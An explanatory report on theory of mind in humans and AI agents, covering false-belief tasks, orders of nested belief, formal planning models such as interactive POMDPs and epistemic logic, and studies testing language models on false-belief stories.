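# Theory of mind and planning in AI agents, and whether higher-order social reasoning can emerge from groups of them

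## What do theory of mind, belief order and agent society mean?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge to others, and to use them to predict or influence what others do. For example, someone who sees a commuter stop, pat every pocket and turn back towards the house supposes that the commuter wants the keys and believes they are at home. Psychologists have studied the ability since the late 1970s, at first in chimpanzees and then in children. AI researchers now study it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and in software agents built from them. Two of their questions are whether agents can reason about what one party thinks another thinks, and whether a group of agents can do so when its members cannot.

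The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), two psychologists who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because people can use inferences about them to predict behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched short videotapes of a human actor trying to get bananas that were out of reach. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all her errors were on one problem, in which the actor had to unload heavy blocks from a box. Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah attributed a purpose and some knowledge to the actor, but they conceded that the experiment could not rule out two other explanations. Sarah might have completed a familiar sequence from memory, or she might have picked what she would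 have done herself. The first explanation is a serious possibility for language models too, since they learn from enormous numbers of human stories.

### What a false-belief task rules out

The best-known test avoids part of this difficulty. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket. *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted the story from a puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. In that study, 23 of 27 typically developing children and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome answered correctly, but only 4 of 20 autistic children did.

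Psychologists call this a false-belief task because the right answer depends on what a character wrongly believes. If Sally had watched Anne move the marble, her belief would be true, and a child could say "the box" simply by reporting where the marble is, without thinking about Sally. Bloom and German (2000) explain that belief and reality must differ for a correct prediction to show that the child takes the belief, and not the state of the world, to cause the action.

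Most three-year-olds fail by naming the place where the object really is. To check whether they have simply lost track of the story, researchers also use a version in which the character sees the move. Three-year-olds typically pass that version and fail the original, as Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) report from a large body of studies. Debbie Zaitchik devised a stricter control in 1990, described in The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*. Sally photographs the ball in its first location, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date just as Sally's belief is, but it involves no mind, so a child who passes this version and fails the original has trouble with minds in particular.

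A child can fail the test because the story demands too much memory or language skill, as Bloom and German also point out. It is also possible to pass without any notion of belief, by using a crude rule such as "people look where they left things", which gives the basket. Changing the story exposes that rule. If a friend phones Sally to tell her about the move, the right answer becomes the box, but the rule still gives the basket. Success across many such changes is therefore much better evidence that a child understands belief than one correct answer to a single story.

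### Counting layers of belief

The order of a theory-of-mind question is the number of nested mental states the respondent has to attribute. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is first-order, and "Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket" is second-order. Higher-order beliefs are those that are second-order or above.

A story in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) makes the orders of belief easy to separate. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. His sister Ayla, who got none, moves it to the toy box. Murat sees her do it as he passes the window, but she does not notice him. Later, when both children are out of the room, their mother finds the chocolate and puts it in the TV stand. If we add to the original story that Murat wrongly thinks Ayla saw him at the window, it also involves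 third-order belief.

| Question | Order | Order if the respondent counts as a layer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the chocolate now? | zero | first | TV stand |
| Where will Murat look for it? | first | second | toy box |
| Where does Ayla think Murat will look? | second | third | drawer |
| Where does Murat think Ayla thinks he will look? | third | fourth | toy box |

The mother's part in the story makes it possible to tell from a child's wrong answer how the child was reasoning. Without it, "toy box" would be both the true location and the place where Murat expects to find the chocolate. A child who gave that answer to the second-order question might have ignored minds altogether, or might have considered Murat's mind and forgotten Ayla's. With the mother in the story, these two mistakes lead to different answers. Arslan and colleagues asked 72 children aged five and six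 such questions, and 17% of the answers were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65% were right for the first-order question and 29% gave the real location. Most of the children who failed were thus reasoning about someone's mind, but one level short of what the question required. Arslan and colleagues attribute this to lack of practice. In their computer model of the child, feedback that an answer is wrong leads to an attempt at the next level up.

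The last row of the table has a similar flaw. Its right answer is also the first-order answer, so a respondent who skipped two layers would still get it right. A question with three "thinks" also doesn't always take three separate steps to solve, so some researchers also count effective order, the number of distinct events needed to settle the successive layers.

Second-order tests go back to a story that Perner and Wimmer published in 1985. John and Mary see an ice-cream van in the park. Each later learns separately that the van has moved to the church, and neither knows that the other has heard. John therefore thinks Mary will go to the park for ice cream, although both know the van is at the church. Children usually pass verbal first-order tasks at about four, and second-order tasks one to three years later. The age also depends on the story. Children typically pass the ice-cream story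 at seven, according to *Desires and beliefs* (2025), a study of younger children. Its participants scored below chance on that story, but the older ones did not score below chance on a comparable story about a chocolate bar.

Theory of mind continues to develop well past childhood. Valle and colleagues (2015) found in *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood* that adolescents and young adults find a third-order false-belief task significantly harder than a second-order one. Premack and Woodruff had already remarked that about four steps of embedding are enough to make people uncomfortable.

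Studies count orders differently, and a reader who overlooks this will credit people or machines with one order too many. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, follow a tradition that counts the respondent's own mental state as the first order. "I think you believe" is then second-order, although it attributes only one state to somebody else. The table's third column uses this count, and subtracting one gives the count in the second column. When Street and colleagues write that adults can generally manage five orders, they mean four in the second column, which agrees with Premack and Woodruff's old estimate.

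### Agents, modules, roles and societies

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. By itself it takes in text and produces text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and adapts its way of acting to the feedback. Engineers turn a language model into an agent by wrapping it in code called a harness. In a card game, for example, the harness writes the state of the game into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns a move, the harness carries it out and records the result, and the loop starts again without a human. The harness can also call outside tools, such as a search engine.

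Theory of mind can therefore enter an agent through the model or the code around it. The term also covers two abilities. An agent with literal theory of mind correctly answers questions about a partner's beliefs, but it may lack functional theory of mind, which is the ability to act well on those beliefs without being asked.

Writers call two different designs "modular". In one, a single agent consists of modules, such as a memory, a planner and a component that predicts what other agents will do. In the other, several agents interact and form an agent society. The members may exchange messages, or they may only see the effects of one another's actions. Each member often has a role, which is a job or persona given in its instructions, such as "buyer" or "critic".

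*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes a family of modular theories in psychology, which hold that humans have a specialised component for attributing mental states, perhaps a product of evolution. Neuroscientists still dispute whether the brain contains such dedicated structures. An engineer who adds a predictor of other agents to a program is building something similar, whether or not these theories are right about people.

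A module can be hard to distinguish from a member of a society, because it may itself be another call to the same language model. Two useful tests are what each part can observe and whether it acts for itself. Two members of a society usually have different histories, so one can be wrong about what the other knows, as Ayla is wrong about Murat. The modules of one agent all serve a single course of action. Assigning roles is a much smaller intervention than either design. A buyer and a seller can run on an identical model with an identical harness and differ only in a few lines of text. If they reason about each other more deeply than the same model does without roles, no added component explains the extra depth.

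### From mindless parts to societies of language models

The hope that social reasoning might arise from an arrangement of parts has a precedent in the prologue to *The Society of Mind*, where Minsky (1986) proposed that one can build a mind from many little parts, "each mindless by itself". He called the parts agents, but they were much simpler than today's agents, roughly on the scale of a simple subroutine in a computer program. In his account, each part does some small thing that needs no thought, and intelligence comes from joining them "in certain very special ways". Minsky made the parts so simple because an explanation of mind that relies on parts with thoughts of their own would "only have gone around in a circle", as Ananthaswamy (2026) quotes him in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*.

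A society of language-model agents does not meet that condition, because every member is a full language model with a harness and may already be capable of a good deal of social reasoning. If such a society solves a second-order problem, that does not show that mindless parts can add up to a mind, since the success may have come from any one member.

The usual word for this, "emergence", obscures the difference. Suppose five agents discuss stories like Ayla's and answer the second-order questions correctly, while a single agent on the same model usually fails. This result could mean three things.

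Working in a group may have drawn out an ability that the model already had. Discussion makes the agents write down who saw what, and the model might have done as well alone if told to go through the characters one by one. An experimenter can test this by giving one agent the whole story, that instruction and as much computation as the group used. If the single agent matches the group, the discussion only prompted the model to use its existing ability.

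Engineers may instead have built the ability in. Perhaps the harness lists the events each character witnessed and shows the model only those Ayla knows about. Most of the perspective-taking then happens in the list. This explanation gains support if success collapses when the experimenter replaces the list with a useless one of the same length, and returns when a different model gets the real list. The replacement must be the same length because deleting the list would also shorten the prompt, which can change a model's answers for unrelated reasons.

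The remaining possibility is an ability or pattern that exists only in the group. This is the most interesting claim and the hardest to establish. Each member must fail alone, even with all the information the team pooled, and no component may supply the answer. The success must also depend on the interaction, which means it should disappear when the experimenter blocks the messages but leaves the agents otherwise unchanged. Some doubt will remain because a model that fails alone under ten different prompts might succeed under an eleventh.

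A pattern that exists only in a group need not involve any theory of mind. Ananthaswamy, who uses the word "emergence" cautiously, gives the example of African termites a few millimetres long that build nests six or seven metres high. No single termite could build such a nest, but this gives no reason to think that the termites or the colony attribute beliefs to anyone. Statisticians sometimes also call patterns across several variables "higher-order", which can be confused with nested belief, so "group-level structure" is a safer name for them. For a society of agents to have a theory of mind that its members lack, the group as a whole would have to work out what someone else believes and use it to predict or influence what that person does, as a child does with Sally.

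## What does a machine have to compute to plan around other minds?

To plan around another person, a machine has to work out what that person believes and wants, predict what they will do, and choose its own action accordingly. Psychologists, computer scientists, economists and logicians have each formalised parts of this process. Their accounts differ most in how they handle false beliefs, which some of the methods that need the least computation cannot represent.

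### Working backwards from behaviour

A planner starts from beliefs and desires and works out what to do. In inverse planning, an observer instead starts from someone's actions and works out which beliefs and desires would have made those actions sensible. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) proposed this as an account of how people understand one another's actions.

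In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to beliefs that may be false. In their main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) share two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched an animation of this walk judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find that truck around the corner, though it was not there.

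By Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation after an action is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability that it would have led to that action. For a single action, the full version is:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

Here A is the action, D the person's desires, S the situation and P what the person perceives. B₀ is the person's belief before perceiving P, B₁ the belief afterwards, and B the two together. Read from right to left, the terms follow the observer's reasoning. The observer starts with a guess about what the person believes and wants, works out what the person could see and how that would change the person's beliefs, and then judges how likely the action was. Baker and colleagues assume that people usually choose the best action but sometimes make mistakes.

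A small version with invented numbers shows how the parts interact. Suppose the student's favourite is either Lebanese or Mexican, with Korean second, and he is sure either that the Lebanese truck is in the far spot or that the Mexican truck is. The observer thinks the four combinations of favourite and belief are equally likely, and assumes that at each step the student takes the better option 90% of the time.

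| Favourite | Truck he expects in the far spot | Before he moves | After he passes the Korean truck | After he turns back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 25% | 45% | 9% |
| Mexican | Mexican | 25% | 45% | 81% |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 25% | 5% | 9% |

Walking past the Korean truck shows that he probably expects his favourite around the corner, but it doesn't show which truck that is. When he turns back, he has already seen the Lebanese truck, so turning back depends only on what he wants. It still raises the probability that he had a false belief from 50% to 82%, because the first step made his belief and desire correlated in the observer's estimate. These results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. If the observer begins 95% sure that he expected the Lebanese truck, the same walk leaves a 59% chance that he prefers Mexican food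 and only a 19% chance that he was wrong about the far spot.

Baker and colleagues compared their full model with the average judgements of 16 people on 73 such scenarios. The correlation was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version in which the student always knows where the trucks are still did fairly well on desires (0.72), but its correlation for beliefs was about zero. However, a simple formula based on the student's walking direction did almost as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77), which weakens the evidence that the full model explains those judgements. The formula did worse in a second experiment, in which people inferred the positions of hidden food carts from someone's search. Its correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.91 for the full model.

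The method assumes that people act rationally. Baker and colleagues left out five of their original 78 scenarios because no rational student would have taken the paths they showed. The problem is also simpler because the student's plans concern only trucks, which have no plans of their own.

### When the other agent is planning too

The standard tool for planning under uncertainty is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions and their effects, what the agent can observe, and the rewards. The agent cannot see the true state, so it assigns a probability to each possible state, revises these probabilities after every observation, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

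The usual illustration is a game with a tiger behind one door and a prize behind the other. The player gains 10 points for finding the prize, loses 100 for meeting the tiger, and loses 1 for each time they listen for a growl. They hear the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so it is better to listen again. After two growls from the same side, the player is 97% sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door has a positive expected value.

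Now suppose a second player is in the same game, and whenever either player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. What the players heard before then no longer helps them locate the tiger, so each needs to know whether the other is about to open a door. An ordinary POMDP can only treat the other player as noise, for example by assuming a 10% chance of each door opening on every turn.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) describes an interactive POMDP, in which the hidden state consists of the physical situation and a model of the other agent, which can include that agent's beliefs and preferences. In a game with a hidden tiger and two players, Ida and Jon, Ida knows that Jon has no idea where the tiger is, so she predicts that he will listen. She then hears a growl from the left. She is now 85% sure that the tiger is there,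 and she can calculate a 74.5% chance that Jon heard the same thing (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). As the game goes on, she uses such estimates to predict his moves. In one three-turn example, she starts without knowing what Jon believes, but by the second turn she can predict with 97% confidence that he will listen, while the noise model's prediction stays at 80%.

These predictions take a lot of computation. Ida has to solve Jon's planning problem for each belief he might hold. If Jon is modelling Ida as well, each of those problems contains a further set about her. With M candidate models at each level, nesting to depth l requires solving on the order of M^l POMDPs. Ten candidates per level means about ten problems at depth one and a thousand at depth three, and even one POMDP can be very hard to solve. With unlimited nesting, an agent can only approximate the answer ever more closely. Gmytrasiewicz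 and Doshi compare the difficulty to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, since a perfect agent would have to model the other's model of itself. An agent that stops at a fixed depth avoids this difficulty, but may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

Random sampling greatly reduces the number of models a planner must consider, but that number still grows exponentially with nesting depth. With K other agents and N samples at each level, *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) gives a bound on the order of (KN)^l models, where l is the depth. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes a method whose computation grows only in proportion to depth. It predicts the other agents with nested Markov decision processes, which assume that an agent sees the true state of the world. This assumption makes deep nesting practical, but it rules out an agent like Sally,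 who is wrong about where her marble is.

### Reasoning one step deeper than the partner

An agent can also save effort by assuming that its partner reasons at one particular depth. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines a series of agents on this assumption. A ToM-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment and picks whatever action looks best. A ToM-1 agent works out what a ToM-0 partner would do and chooses the best response. A ToM-k agent predicts the action of a ToM-(k−1) partner and then picks the action a that maximises Q(s, predicted action, a), where s is the current state and Q is the total reward the agent can expect.

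In one of their games, two players choose A or B without communicating, and both score only if their choices differ. If a ToM-0 player picks A, a ToM-1 player expects A and picks B, a ToM-2 player expects B and picks A, and so on. Players one level apart therefore succeed, while two players at the same level make the same choice and fail. Mu and colleagues also found this pattern with language-model agents. Because ToM-0 and ToM-2 players both pick A, an observer can't tell from that choice how deeply a player reasons.

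Economists call this kind of reasoning level-k. Suppose many people each name a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players choose at random, their average is about 50. A level-1 player therefore says 33, and a level-2 player, expecting everyone else to say 33, says 22. In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a variant called the cognitive hierarchy, in which a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. If a level-2 player thinks half the others are at level 0 and half at level 1, the expected average is about 42 and the best answer is about 28. The mixture is more realistic, but the player has to estimate its proportions.

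Mu and colleagues stop at k = 2, partly because of evidence, including the 2004 work, that people typically reason about others no more deeply than this. Adults can follow about four layers of belief in a story, so they seem to use fewer layers when choosing their own moves than they can understand.

The two kinds of depth are not quite the same, though. In this recursion, a "belief" about the partner is only a predicted action, and both agents see the same state s, so the partner can be wrong about what the other will do but not about where something is. A program could therefore be a ToM-5 agent in this sense without being able to represent the Sally story.

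### Keeping track of who believes what

In epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, a person believes something if it is true in every world they consider possible. While Sally is away, the marble is in the basket in every world she considers possible, so she believes it is there, although it is actually in the box. Someone who had never seen the marble would consider both kinds of world possible and so would have no belief either way.

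The standard rules for belief are called KD45. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets them out as follows, where B p means that a person, here Sally, believes p.

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| K | If B(p → q) and B p, then B q | Sally believes whatever follows from her beliefs |
| D | If B p, then not B(not p) | She never believes both a statement and its opposite |
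| 4 | If B p, then B(B p) | If she believes something, she believes that she does |
| 5 | If not B p, then B(not B p) | If she does not believe something, she believes that she does not |

This logic leaves out the rule that whatever Sally believes is true. Logicians add that rule to describe knowledge, but here it would make false beliefs impossible. The most unrealistic rule is K, which implies that anyone who believes the rules of chess also believes the correct answer to every chess problem.

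Dynamic epistemic logic, which Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Slawomir Solecki helped to develop in the 1990s, adds a way to update beliefs after an event. Besides what happened, the update needs what each person thinks happened. Take the story of Murat and Ayla without their mother, at the point where he secretly sees her move his chocolate from the drawer to the toy box. Three events are relevant:

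- In the "watched move", which is what really happens, Murat knows what is going on, but Ayla thinks it is an unwatched move.
- In the "unwatched move", Ayla knows what she is doing, but Murat thinks nothing has happened.
- In the third event nothing happens, and both children know it.

To find out what Murat believes, we start from the watched move. He knows about it, so he believes the chocolate is in the toy box. To find out what Ayla thinks Murat believes, we start from the same move but then consider what Ayla thinks happened, which is an unwatched move. Murat would think nothing had happened in that case, so Ayla thinks he believes the chocolate is in the drawer. Each extra layer of belief adds one more step of this kind, so the method works for any order, provided that someone has correctly specified what everybody could see.

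Lei and colleagues use a simpler procedure for language models. It builds Ayla's version of the story, then builds Murat's version inside hers, and takes the answer from the result. Anything a character did not see stays as that character last believed it to be. Lei and colleagues prove that the procedure satisfies KD45, largely because building the same character's version twice in a row changes nothing. But it gives each character only one version of the story, whereas ordinary epistemic logic allows a character many possible worlds. It also treats any fact missing from that version as false, so a character has a definite opinion about everything and cannot be undecided between the drawer and the toy box.

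Basic epistemic logic doesn't represent degrees of belief either, so it cannot distinguish a 51% hunch from near certainty. It also doesn't represent desires, which we need to predict where Murat will look. Even if he believes the chocolate is in the toy box, he will go there only if he wants chocolate.

### Changing what someone believes

An agent can predict someone well without knowing how to influence them. In *Planning with Theory of Mind*, Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) argue that psychologists have concentrated too much on prediction. In their example, Harold wants lunch from a food truck that he saw in the north lot that morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will go to the north lot either by thinking about his beliefs or by applying a rule learned from experience, that Harold goes to the last place he saw the truck.

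Now suppose Grace wants Harold to find his lunch. He uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot, so his choice of door predicts well where he will eat. But if she urged him to use that door, he would walk out and turn north. If she suggested that he look out of the south window, he would see the truck and change his mind. To know which suggestion would work, Grace needs a causal model in which what Harold sees changes what he believes, and this belief, together with his desire for Lebanese food, leads him to the south lot.

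She needs the same model to decide whether to tell, ask, show or hide. Telling Harold is easiest, but perhaps their officemate Luke must not find out about the truck. Grace could then announce that there are free T-shirts in the south lot. Both men would believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so only he would go and find the truck. If nobody has tried this before, she could not get the idea from records of past behaviour. She could also pass Harold a note, which would hide the truth from Luke without a lie. A hint might also work, but Harold would have to work out what she wanted him to believe, which requires higher-order reasoning. If Grace is not sure where Harold thinks the truck is, she can ask him, but the question is useful only if at least one possible answer would change what she does next.

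Planning to influence someone takes more computation than predicting what they will do. Grace can predict Harold by running her model of him forward once or a few times, but to influence him she has to search a huge number of possible actions for one that brings about something otherwise unlikely. Ho and colleagues argue that this is why a useful model of a mind has to be abstract. "Harold wants Lebanese food" leaves out how much he wants it and why, but makes it obvious that filling him up with pizza would have the same effect on his plans as telling him the Lebanese food is poisoned. The model's parts must also combine with models of other things. To teach someone that purple squares on a board carry a penalty, a teacher has to think about the squares and the learner's beliefs together, whereas avoiding the penalty only requires thinking about the squares.

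People do not always use theory of mind to influence others. If Grace had to direct Harold to the truck every day, she would soon do it by habit. Ho and colleagues suspect that habits guide much of everyday social life, and they list how to tell habit from real theory of mind as an open question. One success at influencing somebody is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind, as is one correct answer to a false-belief story.

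Interactive POMDPs come closest of the formal accounts to what Grace needs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that an agent can change another's beliefs only by changing something the other can observe. Telling, showing and hiding all fit this description. Their framework also allows an agent to value another's state of mind for its own sake, although they expect that usually only the physical outcome will matter.

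| Account | What it offers a planner | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning | the likely beliefs and desires behind an action | what the observer should do about them |
| Interactive POMDPs | actions chosen for their effect on the world and on other agents' beliefs | an affordable way to nest deeply |
| ToM-k recursion | a cheap best response to a predicted action | false beliefs about the world, and so any reason to tell, show or hide |
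| Epistemic logic | who believes what after each event, at any order | degrees of belief, desires and the choice of an action |

Some entries in the last column are more serious than others. Epistemic logic and inverse planning can each supply the beliefs for a separate planner. Adding false beliefs to the ToM-k recursion is much harder, because each agent would then need its own view of the state, which would bring back much of the computation that an interactive POMDP requires.

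### A general definition from 2026

In June 2026, Cuzzolin complained that researchers kept building partial models without first defining the problem, and proposed a formal definition of machine theory of mind. In this definition, a learning process f takes an agent, or a class of agents, and produces a model m of it. The model takes a description of the current environment and produces "insights" about the agent, such as its intention, emotional state or likely next decision. The process f can change over time. For example, Grace might begin with a model of colleagues in general and learn one that applies only to Harold as she gets to know him.

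The definition makes learning about somebody part of the problem. The interactive POMDP in the tiger game starts with a list of the minds that Jon might have, and the ToM-k recursion starts with a fixed assumption about how the partner thinks. Neither includes a way to discover a kind of agent that its list or assumption left out. Cuzzolin also treats outputs other than predicted action as important, since an observer may want to know why someone made a face over a cup of coffee.

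The definition comes with eight principles. Among other things, a machine should keep updating its models, learn from both watching and interacting, allow for uncertainty and handle higher-order beliefs. It should also look for new evidence when it is unsure, as Grace does when she asks Harold a question. When it has no evidence about someone, it should start by simulating that person with its own way of thinking. Mu and colleagues' agents do something like this when they predict a partner by having a language model play that partner at a lower depth. Cuzzolin finds that each existing approach satisfies only some of the principles. For instance, Bayesian methods such as inverse planning handle uncertainty well but rarely keep learning over time.

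The definition is too permissive to test whether a machine has theory of mind, because it doesn't specify what kind of model m is or what form the insights take. A program could learn from experience the rule that Harold goes to the last place he saw the truck. This rule takes in a situation and predicts where Harold will go, so it seems to meet the definition. The principles exclude it because it cannot deal with uncertainty or with what Harold thinks Grace believes. But they are requirements for a good theory of mind, and Cuzzolin does not provide a way to measure how far a given system meets them.

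## How well do language models track what other people believe?

Models released in 2023 matched adults on simple false-belief stories, but a correct answer does not show how a model reached it. Some researchers therefore change the stories to see when the answers go wrong, while others change the activity inside the model to see what the answers depend on. Most of this work tests literal theory of mind, since the model only answers questions about a character.

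### The dispute over the first results

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave several models 40 false-belief tasks. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but cannot see inside, and the model has to complete a sentence about what she believes is in the bag. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. After Sam opened the bag and looked, it gave "popcorn" 100%. An early version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of the tasks, and its successor solved 70%. GPT-3.5 solved 93%, about the level of a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026).

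Within weeks, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed two of these stories so that the character no longer had a reason to hold the false belief. In the second story, a version of Sally and Anne, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box.

| Change to the story | Belief the story supports | GPT-3.5's answer |
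|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | chocolate (95%) |
| Sam cannot read | no reason to think chocolate | chocolate (98%) |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes the friend | popcorn | chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | chocolate (87%) |
| The box is transparent, and a glass chest replaces the basket | box | chest (94%) |
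| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | box | basket (97%) |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | box | basket (97%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | basket (99%) |

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. A machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails on 213 × 261 scores over 99%, yet it has probably not learned to multiply. For the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn", but a stray double space in the prompt seemed to change this to "chocolate".

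*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks. The published version of Kosinski's study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), had a much stricter design. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. Each task had a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character is not mistaken, and reversed versions of all four. To solve a task, a model had to give 16 correct answers across the eight stories. GPT-3.5 now solved only 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do.

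Part of GPT-3.5's drop comes from the scoring, which requires a model to answer all 16 prompts correctly. If a model answers 90% of prompts correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all 16 right only 19% of the time. By the same calculation, GPT-4 must have answered about 98% of prompts correctly.

The matched stories matter because a model can answer false-belief questions correctly for the wrong reason. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, ran Kosinski's tasks on small open models. One version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 68% when an object moved while the character was away, but only 19% when the character saw it move. Three-year-olds typically show the opposite pattern. The model seems to have tended to name the object's old location, which is the correct answer in a false-belief story. All four Llama models of this size did worse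 when the character was present, though four Qwen models from Alibaba did better.

A failure on an altered story can also have more than one cause. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find the step that models missed. They concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is inside. Inferring what a person believes from what they see is part of theory of mind, though this failure may also look like a gap in physical common sense. Baker and colleagues' formula for inverse planning includes a term for this inference.

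Shapira and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, went beyond Kosinski's two kinds of story and tested models on six sets of tasks. The models had some real successes but did much worse on items designed to defeat shortcuts, such as a story with a transparent container. The researchers concluded that the models relied on superficial cues, like Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, later asked for tests that rule out learned associations, as researchers on animal minds try to do.

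### People also fail some of the altered stories

These criticisms depend on the assumption that people would pass the altered stories. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues checked this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), as part of a study with 1,907 participants. They gave five kinds of test to people and to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, with 15 separate sessions for each model, and wrote new items in case the models had memorised the published ones. People and models were almost perfect on the standard false-belief stories, including the new ones. The GPT models did badly on altered stories like Ullman's, but a group of 757 people also failed half of the alterations.

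This fragility is therefore weaker evidence against models than it first appeared. Some of the altered stories are also awkward. The one with the phone call still includes the statement that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away, which makes "basket" a more understandable answer.

Scores on the test of social blunders can be misleading, because GPT-4 scored lower than Llama 2 despite making the better inference. In one item, Lisa calls her friend Jill's curtains horrible just after Jill has put them up. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is no. GPT-4 scored well below people because it usually replied that the story did not give enough information. When Strachan and colleagues instead asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 was right every time. Llama 2 beat people on the original question,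 but follow-up tests suggested that it tended to attribute ignorance whatever the story said.

### Tests that close off shortcuts

In most false-belief stories, someone leaves, something moves, and the person returns. FANToM, a test that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2023, uses conversations instead. Suppose Linda, Sam and David are chatting, and Linda leaves to take a call. Sam tells David that his new dog is a beagle. Linda returns, and they start talking about holidays. The model has read the whole conversation, but it must keep track of which part Linda missed.

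The test asks what breed Linda thinks the dog is, what David thinks Linda thinks, who knows the breed, and who could answer a question about it. A model that has kept track of Linda's absence should get all of these right, while one that relies on the wording may get only some right. Kim and colleagues found that the models of the time, even when reasoning step by step, often gave such inconsistent answers and did much worse than people.

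ExploreToM, which Melanie Sclar and colleagues presented in 2025, uses a program to build stories from simple actions, such as entering or leaving a room, moving an object, and telling somebody something. After each action, the program updates the state of the world and each character's beliefs, so it can work out the correct answer to any question. It then searches many sequences of actions for those that a particular model is likely to get wrong, and a language model turns them into readable stories. Because the order and number of events vary, a rule such as "name the first location" often gives the wrong answer.

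*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that on stories chosen in this way, GPT-4o answered 9% of questions correctly and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters answered none. These scores are low partly because the search is designed to find failures, so they don't measure how often the models would fail on ordinary stories. They also don't show whether ExploreToM's second-order questions require second-order reasoning.

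Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-4o was released in 2024, and the standard stories can no longer separate the best ones. Partly for this reason, recent work compares models of different sizes or uses situations in which who knows what is more complicated. Trott and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open models from five families in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), the study found that larger models are more sensitive to what a story implies a character knows. People show the same sensitivity, which the statistics of language did not fully explain.

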